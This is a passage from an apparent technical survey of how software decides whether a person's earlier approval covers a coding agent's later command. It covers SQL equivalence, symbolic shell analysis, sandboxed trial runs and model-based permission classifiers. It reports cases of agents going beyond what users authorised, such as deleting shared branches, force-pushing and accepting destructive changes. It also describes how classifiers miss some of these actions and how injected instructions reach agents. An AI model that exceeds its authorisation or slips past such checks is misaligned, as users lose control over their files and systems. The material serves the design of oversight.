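$$\text{UPDATE}(R) = \{\,\text{set}(t) : t \in R,\ \theta(t)\,\} \cup \{\,t \in R : \text{not } \theta(t)\,\},$$

where $\text{set}(t)$ is the row after the change. A deletion leaves the rows that don't meet its condition. An update leaves those rows too, along with the changed versions of the others. Two statements are equivalent if these queries are.

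SQL conditions can be true, false or unknown, so a prover can't describe the rows that remain after a DELETE by negating its condition. If an order's total is missing, `total < 10` is unknown, and a DELETE with that condition keeps the row. `WHERE NOT (total < 10)` would omit that order, because the negation of unknown is also unknown. The prover has to select the rows for which the condition is not true, whether it is false or unknown.

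Many of these statements are easier to compare than general queries. If an UPDATE or DELETE uses no other tables and no nested queries, it treats each row separately, a property that Campbell and colleagues call tuple independence. Two such statements have the same effect on every table if they have the same effect on every single-row table. A solver can therefore check one row with unknown values, and the result holds for tables of any size, without a limit like SQLution's.

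Campbell and colleagues use the example of a shop that drops the shipping fee for orders of at least 50 dollars, and consider what would have happened with a threshold of 60. For a single order, the two updates give

$$\text{fee}_1 = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if price} \ge 50 \\ \text{fee} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{fee}_2 = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if price} \ge 60 \\ \text{fee} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

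The results differ if the price is at least 50 but below 60 and the old fee isn't zero. The sample data contain one such order, from Alex in the UK, with a price of 50 and a fee of 5. Approving the first update would also cover the second, because the first sets the same new fee on every order that the second changes.

This conclusion can fail when the update is part of a longer sequence. In the example, the shop's next statement adds 5 dollars to the fee for UK orders of up to 100 dollars. Under the approved sequence, Alex's fee goes from 5 dollars to 0 and back to 5, so it ends up unchanged. With the higher threshold, the fee stays at 5 and then rises to 10. Each statement in the new sequence passes the containment test on its own, but the sequence makes a change that the approved one didn't, so the prover has to compare whole transactions.

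*Equivalence-Invariant Algebraic Provenance for Hyperplane Update Queries* (2020) offers a different method for a restricted class of transactions, in which each statement selects rows by the rows' own column values. The method attaches to each row an algebraic expression recording how the row was produced. Two transactions produce equivalent expressions exactly when the transactions are equivalent.

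### Triggers and application code

A statement can also change tables it doesn't mention, because a database can automatically run code, called a trigger, when a certain kind of change occurs. The model in *Strong and Provably Secure Database Access Control* (2015) includes triggers that run their own INSERT or DELETE statements. If a shop has a trigger that adds a row to a `refunds` table for every deleted order, deleting an order may also cause a payment.

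Two statements can leave the same rows in a table and still set off different triggers. In PostgreSQL, `DELETE FROM orders` and `TRUNCATE orders` both empty the table, but only the first runs the triggers for deletion. Setting the fee to zero on orders where it is already zero doesn't change those orders, but it can still run a trigger for each of them. A prover that compares only the rows in `orders` would miss both differences.

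A prover can account for triggers by treating each one as part of the statement and comparing every table it can affect. This is straightforward if the trigger contains a simple INSERT. If it runs a program with loops or sends a message to another system, the prover may be unable to reach an answer. The proof holds only while the triggers stay the same, so a matcher should discard it when an administrator changes them.

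Agents often reach a database through an application's API and never see the SQL. A person's approval for the call `deleteSub(100)`, which removes subscriber 100, may still be in force after the application is updated. *Verifying Equivalence of Database-Driven Applications* (Wang, Dillig and colleagues, 2017) presents a tool called Mediator that can compare the old and new versions even if they organise their data differently. In one example, the old version stores each subscriber's filter settings in the subscriber table, and the new version stores them in a separate table.

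Mediator looks for a relation between the old database and the new one. Here the relation is that joining the two new tables gives back the old one. Mediator then proves that the relation holds when both databases are empty, that every pair of corresponding operations preserves it, and that corresponding queries return the same results as long as it holds. The two versions therefore return the same results after any sequence of operations, however long. Mediator succeeded on 20 of 21 test applications, and on ten of the eleven real ones it took less than 50 seconds on average.

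Equivalence here means that users get the same answers from the application's queries. Suppose the new `deleteSub` removed the subscriber but left the old filter settings in their table. Mediator could still prove the versions equivalent because none of the application's queries would return those settings, even though the leftover data would matter to someone who approved the deletion for privacy reasons.

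### Analysing a shell script without running it

Shell commands are harder because the shell mostly starts other programs, whose effects depend on files, variables and settings. *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects* (Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, SOSP 2026) describes SaSh, a tool that predicts the effects of shell scripts. SaSh uses path conditions and command specifications to look for dangerous bugs in a single script. It doesn't compare two actions, but a prover for approvals would need the same two components.

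Their main example is a bug from 2015 in the Linux version of Steam, a program for buying and playing games. Its update script was meant to delete the old version from Steam's folder. These are the two important lines:

```
STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"
rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*
```

The first line finds the script's folder. `$0` is the path the user used to start the script, and `${0%/*}` removes the last slash and everything after it, so `/opt/steam/update.sh` becomes `/opt/steam`. The script then enters that folder and stores its full path in `STEAMROOT`. The second line deletes everything in the folder.

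If the user starts the script from its own folder as `update.sh`, there is no slash to remove. The `cd` command tries to enter a folder called `update.sh` and fails, so the `echo` doesn't run and `STEAMROOT` is empty. The last line then becomes `rm -rf /*`, which deletes every file on the computer that the user has permission to delete.

SaSh finds this by symbolic execution, which means running a program on unknowns in place of concrete values. It begins with an unknown value for `$0`. At the `&&`, the script can continue in two ways, so SaSh follows both and records what must be true on each. This record is the path condition:

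- `cd` succeeds, and `STEAMROOT` is the path of the folder it entered.
- `cd` fails, and `STEAMROOT` is empty.

At the last line, SaSh looks up its specification for `rm`. A command's specification lists what the command needs to work and what it changes if it succeeds or fails. In the specification for `rm`, a successful `rm -rf` deletes all the paths given to it. SaSh then uses an SMT solver to check whether any path condition allows an important folder to be deleted, and the second condition does.

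One repair is to run `rm` only if `STEAMROOT` isn't empty. The path condition then requires the variable to be both empty and not empty. The solver finds that this is impossible, so SaSh gives no warning. ShellCheck, a popular tool that searches the text of scripts for suspicious patterns, gives the same warning before and after the repair.

*From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again* (Lazarek, Jung and colleagues, 2025) shows two other attempted repairs that differ by a single character. The first deletes the files if the folder is not the root of the disk, and the second, which uses `=` instead of `!=`, deletes them only if it is. A text comparison can detect the changed character, but only an analysis of the script's behaviour can show that the first version is safe and the second can only do harm.

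In the full Steam script, 342 lines and 83 branches separate the two important lines. If all those branches were independent, there would be about $10^{25}$ paths. SaSh therefore explores the branches with destructive commands first, and it found the bug in 4.8 seconds.

Lazarek and colleagues also ran SaSh on 61 real scripts with 116 known bugs. It found 97 of the bugs within one second and 115 within a minute, while ShellCheck found 42. When they gave SaSh the corrected scripts, it raised no false alarms about the fixed bugs. On a separate set of 119 correct scripts, it finished analysing 110 within a minute, but three were still unfinished after an hour. It also found 70 previously unknown bugs in 44 open-source projects.

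An approval matcher could catch the one bug that SaSh missed. The bug is in a script for installing Debian, a version of Linux. When a user asks the script to print a list of the packages it needs, it prints the list and then deletes the folder the user named. SaSh can't treat this as a bug in general, because deleting a folder that the user named is often correct. An approval matcher could compare the deletion with what the person agreed to, which was to print a list.

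### Why a bug finder's assumptions don't suit approvals

SaSh assumes that a command succeeded unless the script explicitly tests whether it did. Almost any command can fail, and `rm a b c` can fail on any combination of its three files, so exploring every failure would take too long and produce warnings about nearly every script. SaSh can miss some problems and still be useful as a bug finder, but an approval matcher that misses an effect lets an unapproved action run.

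Suppose a person approved `rm -rf /shop/api/build`, and the agent proposes `cd /shop/api; rm -rf build`. If `cd` succeeds, both commands delete the same folder. But because of the semicolon, the shell continues even if `cd` fails, and `rm` deletes the `build` folder in whatever directory the agent was already in. SaSh's assumption would exclude that case, so a matcher built on it would wrongly match the two commands. With `&&` instead of the semicolon, `rm` runs only if `cd` succeeds, and the match would be correct.

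A bigger problem is that SaSh assumes a command has no effects if it has no specification for that command. This avoids false alarms in a bug finder. In a containment test, however, any approval would cover any unknown program, because an action with no effects never goes beyond what someone approved.

SaSh also runs most loops only three times, and it doesn't track what files contain, so writing "1" or "2" to the same file counts as the same change. Its specification for `rm` treats `-i`, which asks before each deletion, like `-f`, which doesn't. These simplifications matter little when checking whether a script might delete someone's home folder, but they could make a matcher treat two quite different actions as the same.

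Designers who wanted to use such a tool for approvals would have to reverse these assumptions, so that any command might fail, an unknown command might do anything, and a loop that goes past the limit leads to "unknown". This makes the analysis slower. Without its optimistic assumption and other shortcuts, SaSh found at most 97 of the 116 bugs within the time limits that Lazarek and colleagues tried. The slowdown may be acceptable for agents, though, because many of their commands are a single line with only a few possible paths.

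Writing the specifications takes more work. Lazarek and colleagues wrote SaSh's by hand, for a small set of commands. Their 2025 paper proposes using a language model to read a command's manual and work out which options it accepts. A program then runs the command with many combinations of options in test environments and records what it does. The tests can catch errors in the manual or the model's reading of it, but they can't cover every file system or version of the command. A specification that comes from tests is therefore good evidence rather than a proof, and a person should review it before a matcher depends on it.

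### Comparing two programs

To compare two programs, a prover can describe each one by its path conditions and their effects and ask a solver for an input on which the descriptions differ. Suppose a person approved a script that deletes old backups. The user says how many days of backups to keep, and the script raises any number below 30 to 30. Write $d$ for the number the user gives and $k$ for the number of days the script keeps. Its description, or symbolic summary, is

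$$(d < 30 \text{ and } k = 30) \text{ or } (d \ge 30 \text{ and } k = d).$$

Suppose the agent edits the script. If it changes `<` to `<=`, the only input that takes a different path is 30, and the script keeps 30 days either way. The solver finds no difference, so the programs are equivalent. If the agent changes the minimum from 30 to 7, the solver can return $d = 10$ as a counterexample, because the approved script would keep 30 days of backups and the new one would keep only 10.

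The rest of the script may be long, with a loop that deletes the backups one at a time. Unrolling that loop would be slow, and Badihi, Akinotcho and colleagues (2020), in *ARDiff*, point out that a check that stops after five rounds can miss a difference in the sixth. But if the agent hasn't changed the loop, the prover may not need to analyze it. Person, Dwyer and colleagues (2008), in *Differential symbolic execution*, were among the first to use this idea. Their method replaces each piece of unchanged code with an unknown function. The solver may assume only that the function gives equal outputs for equal inputs. If both scripts reach the loop with the same $k$ and the same files, the loop does the same thing in both.

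Methods of this kind, also known as regression verification, work best when two programs share most of their code. This suits agents well, because they often edit a script and run it again, and most of the new script is text that the person has already approved. The methods would help much less with a script that the agent has rewritten from scratch.

Hiding the unchanged code can also remove a fact that the proof needs. In an example from Badihi and colleagues, both versions of a program set `acc` to 200. The old version later divides by `200 + bess`, and the new one divides by `acc + bess`. The divisors are equal, but once an unknown function replaces the line that sets `acc`, the solver can't deduce that `acc` is 200. ARDiff therefore first hides all the unchanged code, then reveals pieces of it until the solver can reach a conclusion. It proved 63 of 73 equivalent pairs, while differential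 symbolic execution on its own proved 35. The pairs were mostly short mathematical functions, and the method assumes that every program finishes and has no effects beyond the values it returns. For shell scripts, the prover would have to treat the whole file system as one of those values.

When the programs differ, the result can improve the prompt. Person (2009), a dissertation also called *Differential symbolic execution*, describes differences as sets of inputs together with their effects. For the backup script, the prompt could show that the new version keeps fewer backups whenever the user asks for less than 30 days, which is more informative than the edited line.

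When the agent has changed the code inside a loop, the prover needs a relation between the two programs that every iteration of the loop preserves, like the one Mediator finds between two databases. Automatic methods can find such a relation for some loops but not all.

The other limit is commands without a specification, but hiding code helps here too. Suppose both the approved script and the new one begin by running the same company tool with the same arguments. The prover can treat the tool as an unknown function, and the scripts match if everything else in them matches. For this to work, the state must include everything the tool reads, such as the clock and any data it fetches from the network. If the new script runs the tool a second time, or changes a file the tool reads before running it, the prover can't rule out new effects.

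The table shows what a sound prover could conclude about each of the six actions that come after a person approves `rm -rf build`, and what information it would need.

| Later action | What it could conclude | What it would have to know |
|---|---|---|
| `rm -r -f ./build` | same effects in every state | how `rm` reads its options |
| `rm -rf build`, in another directory | deletes a different folder | the working directory |
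| `find build -delete` | same deletions, and the same exit code if `build` exists | a specification of `find` |
| `rm -rf build dist` | goes further if `dist` exists | how `rm` treats several paths |
| `rm -rf build/cache` | within the approved deletions | that `build` is a real folder, not a link |
| `npm run clean` | same deletions while the script stays as it is | the contents of `package.json` and a specification of `npm` |

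With this information, a prover could get all six right, compared with three for the canonical form. Someone would have to specify `rm` and `find` only once, and every user could share the specifications. `npm run clean` is harder in general, because many projects' scripts start a compiler or build tool that nobody has specified, so the prover can't tell what the command would delete.

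## Fourth view: run the action on a copy and compare the changes

A program can list the files that `npm run clean` deletes by running the command on a copy of the project and checking which ones disappear. On the fourth view, the person approves a list of changes like this one. A later action may then run without an approval prompt if a trial run on a copy makes no changes beyond those on the list.

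The argument for this view is that people care about what happens to their files, so a prompt should show them the changes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Prompts that didn't show a command's effects contributed to 31 of the reports, and filters that judged commands by their text contributed to 52. For example, anyone who approves a routine-looking request to run `python3 setup.py` approves whatever the script contains.

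A trial also doesn't require a specification of what the command does. To predict the effects of `npm run clean` without running it, a prover needs a specification of npm and the contents of `package.json`. In a trial, npm runs and reads the file itself. The result holds only for the state in which the trial runs, but that is enough if the real action follows immediately. Like a prover, a trial needs a time limit because it might never finish.

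### How `try` records changes

Copying the whole disk before every command would be slow. `try`, a Linux tool, copies only the files that a command changes. Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, in *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*, describe how it works in a paper that won a best paper award at OSDI 2026, a conference on operating systems. Suppose a user types `try rm -rf build`:

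1. `try` creates an empty folder to hold the changes. It then uses OverlayFS, a part of the Linux kernel that presents several folders as one. The real files form the bottom layer, which the command can read but not change, and the empty folder is the top layer.
2. `try` starts the command in a private view where the combined layers look like the ordinary disk. When the command opens a file, OverlayFS looks in the top layer first and then among the real files.
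3. If the command changes a file, OverlayFS copies the file to the top layer and changes the copy. If the command deletes a file, OverlayFS puts a marker called a whiteout in the top layer. The file disappears from the private view but stays on the disk.
4. When the command ends, `try` lists what is in the top layer. The user can apply all the changes, discard them all or select some of them by path. To apply them, `try` moves the new files into place and deletes whatever has a marker.

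The user can also keep the top layer and run another command on top of it, so an agent could edit, compile and test a program before anyone reviews the changes.

A preview is good evidence about the run it shows, but weak evidence about the next run. In one of Lamprou and colleagues' examples, a language model writes a cleanup script with the same mistake as the Steam updater. If the user starts the script in the way that triggers the bug, `try` lists `/home` and `/etc` as deleted, and the user can discard the changes. If the user starts it by its full path, the list contains only the files the script was meant to delete, so it doesn't reveal the bug. SaSh can find such a bug in either case because it treats the path as unknown.

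### The tests of `try` and its limits

Lamprou and colleagues tested `try` on 25 workloads, including five scripts that ChatGPT wrote. One script updated the timestamps of 10,000 files, another compressed files, and the others searched for files, extracted errors from a log and sorted a file with 10 million lines. Applying the changes left the disk in the same state as an ordinary run, and discarding them left it unchanged. The scripts took between 1.1 and 1.9 times as long as usual.

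Much of the time `try` adds is fixed. A test program that created no files took 165 milliseconds under `try`, mostly for setting up and removing the private view. That is negligible for a long build but large for a very short command. Some standard commands took up to 8.3 times as long when `try` also logged each file they opened. The added time would be small for an agent that already waits several seconds for its model's next message.

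All five ChatGPT scripts did what the user had asked, so these tests don't measure whether people notice a harmful change in a long list. The evidence on that is anecdotal. Lamprou and colleagues report that users often discard changes when a command has written outside the expected folder or touched more files than expected. An add-on uses a language model to summarize long lists, but then the person relies on the summary being right.

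The project page for binpash's `try` warns against using it to run commands that the user doesn't already trust. Network calls go through by default, so a program can send data or place an order during the trial, though an option turns the network off. Lamprou and colleagues designed `try` to catch accidents, not to stop hostile programs that attempt to get around it. Commands appear to run as the administrator inside the private view, which can change how some programs behave, including npm.

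These limits matter more for agents than for people typing their own commands, because a web page or project file can contain instructions that lead an agent to propose a hostile command. An approval matcher built on `try` would therefore need a real sandbox around each trial.

### Dry runs and database transactions

Some commands can preview their own effects. `git clean -n` lists the files that `git clean` would delete, but `rm` has no such option. A built-in dry run is fast because it skips the work. In Lamprou and colleagues' tests of five commands, built-in dry runs averaged 0.03 seconds, compared with 0.26 seconds for a full run under `try`.

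A dry run uses separate code from the real run, so the two can disagree. The log file from a dry run of `rsync`, which copies files between folders or computers, left out some effects, while `try` reported them all. Someone also has to write a dry run for each command and keep it accurate, much like a specification for a prover.

Databases can run a statement for real and then undo it. In PostgreSQL, a matcher could send:

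```
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'cancelled' RETURNING id;
ROLLBACK;
```

`BEGIN` opens a transaction, a group of statements that take effect together or not at all. `RETURNING id` lists the orders that the statement deletes, and `ROLLBACK` restores them. Triggers also run inside the transaction, so if one adds a row to the `refunds` table when an order is deleted, the matcher can read that row before the rollback without analysing the trigger's code. The matcher still has to identify which tables to read, because `RETURNING` lists only rows from `orders`.

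A rollback doesn't reset the counters that number new rows or undo a trigger's calls to other systems. The deletion also locks the affected orders until the transaction ends, so the program shouldn't keep the transaction open for an hour while waiting for a reply.

The program can instead roll back, show the person the list and run the statement again after they approve. If the second list matches the approved one, the program sends `COMMIT`, which makes the deletion permanent. Otherwise it rolls back and asks the person again. This works very well for approvals because the program checks the same deletion that takes effect. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) extends the idea to an agent's whole task. The system keeps the task's changes only if they meet certain conditions, and otherwise reverses or compensates for them.

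### Terraform's saved plans

Terraform manages cloud servers and similar infrastructure. An administrator describes the desired servers in configuration files. Terraform compares the description with its record of what exists and produces a plan, which lists what it would create, change or delete. According to HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*, the administrator can save the plan to a file, and applying that file makes only the listed changes, without another prompt. Approving a saved plan therefore means approving specific changes.

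Terraform refuses to apply a saved plan if its record has changed since the plan was made. A reply to kansberry's *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* explains that each new version of the record gets a higher serial number, and the plan stores the number of the version it was based on. If the numbers differ when someone applies the plan, Terraform stops. The error message in Satish B (2026), *Getting error (Inconsistent dependency lock file)*, shows that Terraform also stops if the project's selected external dependencies have changed since the plan was made. An unsaved preview has no such protection, and HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* advises checking again before making the changes.

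The serial number is a strict test, because a change to an unrelated server in the same record also blocks the plan. But it can also miss changes, because it tracks Terraform's record rather than the servers. If someone reconfigures a server by hand, the number stays the same until Terraform next updates the record.

A plan is also a prediction, since Terraform doesn't build the servers on a copy first. Some values, such as a new server's identifier, appear only as "known after apply". HashiCorp's *Inaccurate modifications in the Terraform plan* describes a plan that lists changes to two resources but changes only one when applied. This happens because Terraform can't read some of the data until it applies the plan. The error is harmless for an approval, because the person has already approved the one change that Terraform makes.

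### Previews built for agents

Several systems from 2026 give agents previews of this kind. Turso's AgentFS puts changes in a layer over the user's files, much as `try` does. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) presents BranchFS, which lets an agent attempt several solutions in separate branches and keep one.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, which shows the agent a list of changed files after every command. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong, but it can't approve its own changes. The user reviews the remaining changes before they reach the real disk.

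Zhong and colleagues tested this with 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Claude Code, using a model from early 2026, noticed the damage and undid it in 8 of them. In the other 3, it saw the changes and accepted them. One was a deployment script that copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original, which the agent took for normal behaviour. The user could still have rejected the changes when reviewing them. Even a complete and accurate list of changes doesn't show whether anyone wanted them.

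Reading a file leaves no change to review and can't be undone, so YoloFS asks before a command reads a sensitive path. Choosing "don't ask again" applies to that path, whichever command reads it. By contrast, Zhong and colleagues describe a case where Codex offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, which would have covered every edit made with that command. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS needed 0.4 prompts per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code without it. Codex also averaged 0.4, because its sandbox lets most commands run without a prompt.

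### Comparing two sets of changes

To compare a new trial with an approved one, a matcher can record each change as a triple

$$(\text{path},\ \text{content before},\ \text{content after}),$$

with a hash in place of each content and $\varnothing$ for a missing file. Deleting `build/app.js` gives $(\texttt{build/app.js},\ h,\ \varnothing)$, where $h$ is the hash of the deleted file. The approval covers the new action if every triple from the new trial is among the approved ones.

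Comparing whole triples is often too strict. After a rebuild, `app.js` may have different content and so a different $h$, and the matcher would prompt the user again about a routine deletion. Comparing only the path and the kind of change avoids the repeated prompt, but it allows the deletion even if a colleague has since replaced the file with handwritten code.

For the wide reading of an approval, the matcher can run the approved command and the new one on separate copies of the current files and compare the results. `rm -rf build` and `find build -delete` then match regardless of what the folder contains. Each later action requires two trial runs.

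How a tool reports changes also matters. `try` reports a renamed file as one deletion and one creation, while the dry run of the `rename` command reports a rename. A hash of a spreadsheet shows only that the file changed. *StagedWorkspace* (2026), a system for agents that work on documents, shows changes by row and cell, which is much more useful to the person deciding.

Reading every file to compare its content takes time. *Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) describes a system in which an agent works in a copy of the project and the user approves the changes at the end. Checking a project of 1,000 files took 542 milliseconds when the system compared every file's content, and 7 milliseconds when it skipped files whose size and modification time hadn't changed.

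A program can disguise an edit so that this faster check misses it. In Aegis OS, such an edit stays in the copy and never reaches the real project. A small tool called *oops-sh 0.2.0* has a similar weakness on macOS, but it is more dangerous there because the command changes the real files. The tool restores them only if the user asks, so a change it doesn't detect may remain.

### Timestamps, build identifiers and other noise

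Two runs of the same command often produce different files. A compiled program may contain the time of the build or a random identifier, so its hash changes even when the source code stays the same. Recent versions of npm also write a log file in the user's home folder for each run. A matcher that counted all these differences would rarely find a match.

One way to identify noise is to run the approved command twice on identical copies and ignore whatever differs between the results. Another is to list things that never count, such as timestamps or certain folders.

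Each exception can hide a real effect. One of the five ChatGPT scripts only updated the timestamps of 10,000 files, so a matcher that ignored timestamps would report no effect. Build tools such as `make` use timestamps to determine what to recompile, so the script could trigger hours of work. The `.git` folder, where Git keeps a project's history, changes constantly during ordinary work, but a matcher that ignored it would miss a command that deletes the history. Somebody still has to decide which effects count, as with canonical forms.

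### Applying the recorded changes or running the command again

Once the comparison succeeds, the program can apply the changes it recorded or run the command again on the real files. Applying the recorded changes gives exactly the result the program checked. A second run may give a different result, because the command may depend on the time, random numbers or data from the network. For example, `npm install` might download a package version released after the first run.

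However, the real files may have changed since the trial. Suppose an agent edits one line of `config.json` in the copy while the user edits another line of the original. `try` applies a changed file by replacing the original, which would erase the user's edit. *StagedWorkspace* stores a hash of the original file with each proposed change and treats the change as stale if the hash no longer matches the current file.

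Aegis OS keeps both edits if they affect different lines. To do this, it compares the file as it was when the agent started with the user's current version and the agent's version. But nobody has seen the combined file, and it can be wrong even if both edits were right. For example, the user may have renamed a function that the agent's new line calls. Zhao includes an optional step to catch such errors, which runs the project's tests on the combined files before anything reaches the real project.

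When a command deletes a `build` folder containing 40 files, OverlayFS records one marker for the folder instead of 40 deletions. Applying the marker removes whatever the folder contains by then, including notes that a colleague saved there during the review. If the approval is read narrowly, as covering only those 40 files, a matcher has to list them at the end of the trial and check the folder against that list before it applies the marker.

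### The six later actions

Suppose a person approved `rm -rf build` in `/shop` after seeing a list of the 40 files it would delete. The table shows what would happen in a trial of each of the six later actions, assuming that the same 40 files are back in `build` and that the matcher ignores npm's log file.

| Later action | Changes in the trial | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `rm -r -f ./build` | the same 40 deletions | runs (correct) |
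| `rm -rf build`, in `/shop/api` | deletions in `/shop/api/build` | asks (correct) |
| `find build -delete` | the same 40 deletions | runs (correct) |
| `rm -rf build dist` | the 40 deletions and everything in `dist` | asks (correct) |
| `rm -rf build/cache` | some of the 40 deletions | runs (correct) |
| `npm run clean` | the same 40 deletions | runs (correct) |

All six results are correct. A prover would get them right too, but it would need specifications of `rm`, `find` and npm, which this method doesn't. If someone edits the `clean` script to delete `dist` too, the next trial will show the additional deletions.

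The comparison is only valid for one run, though, so every later run needs its own trial. A trial also misses changes that happen after it ends. If the agent edits the `clean` entry in `package.json` without running it, the trial shows one changed line, and the deletions happen later, when someone runs the script. Aegis OS has special checks for `package.json`, `Makefile` and other files that can cause commands to run, and a matcher should probably never treat changes to such files as routine.

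In the backup example, a later `rm -rf notes` still passes the comparison, although it may delete the only copy. If the `clean` script sends a usage report to a server, the list of changed files won't show this.

### Emails and payments

An agent can't send an email as a test and then take it back. The same is true of payments, public posts and most orders, which are among the actions people most want to approve.

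One reply is to rehearse the action with test accounts. Payment companies commonly provide a test version of their service that accepts realistic requests without moving money, and a company can redirect its agent's emails to an internal address. The rehearsal can then show that the agent would request a 200-dollar payment to the supplier for a certain invoice. But a test account has its own data and settings, so the rehearsal is much weaker evidence of what would follow from the real request. The real account may have too little money in it, or the supplier may get an automatic notice of every payment.

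Another reply is to delay sending. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes file changes in a copy and holds messages and API calls in an outbox until it has checked the whole task. In the paper's example, an agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step looks reasonable, but the check can detect that the message draws on the secret and block it from being sent. A matcher for approvals could use the same outbox to compare the recipient, text and amount of each waiting request with what the person approved.

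Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks that each led to a forbidden effect. Cordon stopped all 45 in time, while defences modelled on existing products stopped 14. In one task, a cleanup command stayed inside the folder it was allowed to change, but the trial run showed that it would delete more files than the policy permitted. The tasks covered risks that Cordon is designed to detect, so the perfect score doesn't show how well it would handle risks its designers hadn't thought of.

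Delayed sending works badly when the agent needs an answer before it can continue. An agent booking a flight may need the booking number to choose a seat, but it can't get that number while the booking request is still in the outbox. The program has to either send the request, which ends the rehearsal at that point, or let the agent continue with a placeholder, as a Terraform plan does for values that are known only after it is applied.

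Some systems let such requests through and try to reverse them if the task fails. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) delays effects that can wait and compensates for reversible ones that have already happened, for example by cancelling a booking. The airline still sees a booking and a cancellation, and may charge for both. Someone who approved neither could reasonably object, so the program should ask for approval before making a booking it may have to cancel.

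The outbox also contains only the request. It may hold a call that cancels order 7, but the refund and the email to the customer come from the shop's server after the call arrives. To compare them, the matcher would need a test copy of the server or a reliable description of what the server does.

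## Fifth view: stop matching actions

Text comparison, canonical forms, proofs and trial runs are all ways to decide whether an old approval covers a new action. Some designers would rather avoid that decision. A program could have a language model judge every action on its merits, or ask the person every time and let each approval count only once. It could also confine the agent so that most of its actions need no approval.

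### A model judges each action afresh

Claude Code has a setting called auto mode, in which a language model makes most of the approval decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts and that many had stopped paying close attention to them. Willison's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic made auto mode the default on most plans in August, citing a test in which it would have stopped far more dangerous commands than human reviewers did.

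The best argument for this approach is that a fresh judgement can consider what the user wants now. `rm -rf build` makes sense after "start again with a clean build" but is suspicious after "why is the build slow?". A stored rule treats both cases alike. The model also doesn't need a similar approved action, so it can allow a harmless command that nobody has seen before.

In auto mode, Claude Code immediately runs tools that only read or search, actions that match the user's narrow allow rules, and edits to files in the project, which the user can review later through version control. It sends most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, to the classifier, a model that allows or blocks each one. When auto mode starts, Claude Code drops allow rules broad enough to let arbitrary code run, such as a rule for any `python` command or for a package manager's `run` command. Otherwise,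 a rule like `npm run *` would let `npm run clean` bypass the classifier whatever the script contained.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations because the agent might persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also removes the results of tool calls, because hostile instructions usually arrive in files and web pages. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier performed worse on actions that went beyond what the user wanted when it also saw the explanations and results. When it saw only the tool calls, it let the fewest dangerous actions through but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

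As a result, the classifier gets little information about the state. If an agent tries to cancel job `abc123`, the classifier's input doesn't show whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up. If the agent wrote the `clean` script during the session, the script's text appears in a tool call, so the classifier can evaluate it. But if the script was already in `package.json`, the input may include only `npm run clean`.

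Its instructions are to judge what a command would do, however it is written, and to treat commands joined by `&&` as a single action. This helps with `cd packages/api && rm -rf build`, which Claude Code's allow rules check in two parts. If no allow rule lets the command through first, the classifier checks both parts together and can consider which folder the command deletes. The classifier should also treat anything the agent chose to do as unauthorised unless the user asked for it. In one incident from Anthropic's log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent began deleting branches on the shared server. Auto mode would block this because the user may have meant only the local copies.

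### Two stages and their error rates

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model is told to block if in doubt and gives a one-word verdict without reasoning. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the model considers the same input again and reasons step by step before deciding. The table shows how often each arrangement was wrong.

| Test actions | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
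|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | blocked a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | allowed a dangerous action | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | allowed a dangerous action | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An action is overeager when the agent is trying to help but does more than the user authorised. Because the second stage can only overturn a block, it removes most of the false alarms but also releases some dangerous actions. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

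A wrong block usually causes little disruption, because the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and brings in the user.

Anthropic also examined the dangerous actions that the classifier allowed. In most of them, the classifier had identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" as consent to force-push (overwrite a branch's published history). In other cases, it treated the user's approval of a similar earlier action as consent to the new one.

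This is a false match, even though the system was supposed to avoid matching. Without stored rules, the model still has to decide how far the user's earlier words and approvals extend, which is the containment question again. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions but found no change that helped more than it hurt.

### How well models judge equivalence

A model could also compare the new action directly with the approved one, but models seem to do this much less reliably than a sound prover. In February 2025, Li and colleagues tested 17 models on the 2,400 program pairs in *EquiBench*. The best, OpenAI's o3-mini, was right on 78.0% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

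When two programs looked very different, o3-mini tended to judge them not equivalent, even when they were. Among pairs of graphics-chip programs where a compiler had reorganised the loops and the use of memory, it recognised 27.5% of the equivalent pairs and 90.5% of the different ones. In an approval matcher, this bias would mostly cause needless prompts. But small changes could also mislead the model. Li and colleagues took an equivalent pair that o3-mini had judged correctly and removed an instruction that makes parallel threads wait for one another. o3-mini still judged the programs equivalent, though they no longer were.

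Newer results are better but still far from sound. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (Sun, Uchôa, Gheyi and colleagues, 2026) used people's solutions to programming contest problems in C++, Java and Python. It counted two solutions as equivalent if both passed the contest's tests, and as different if only one did. The best of the nine models tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, recognised 80% to 84% of the equivalent pairs when both programs were in the same language. It also recognised 83% to 93% of the different pairs, so it would have falsely matched the other 7% to 17%.

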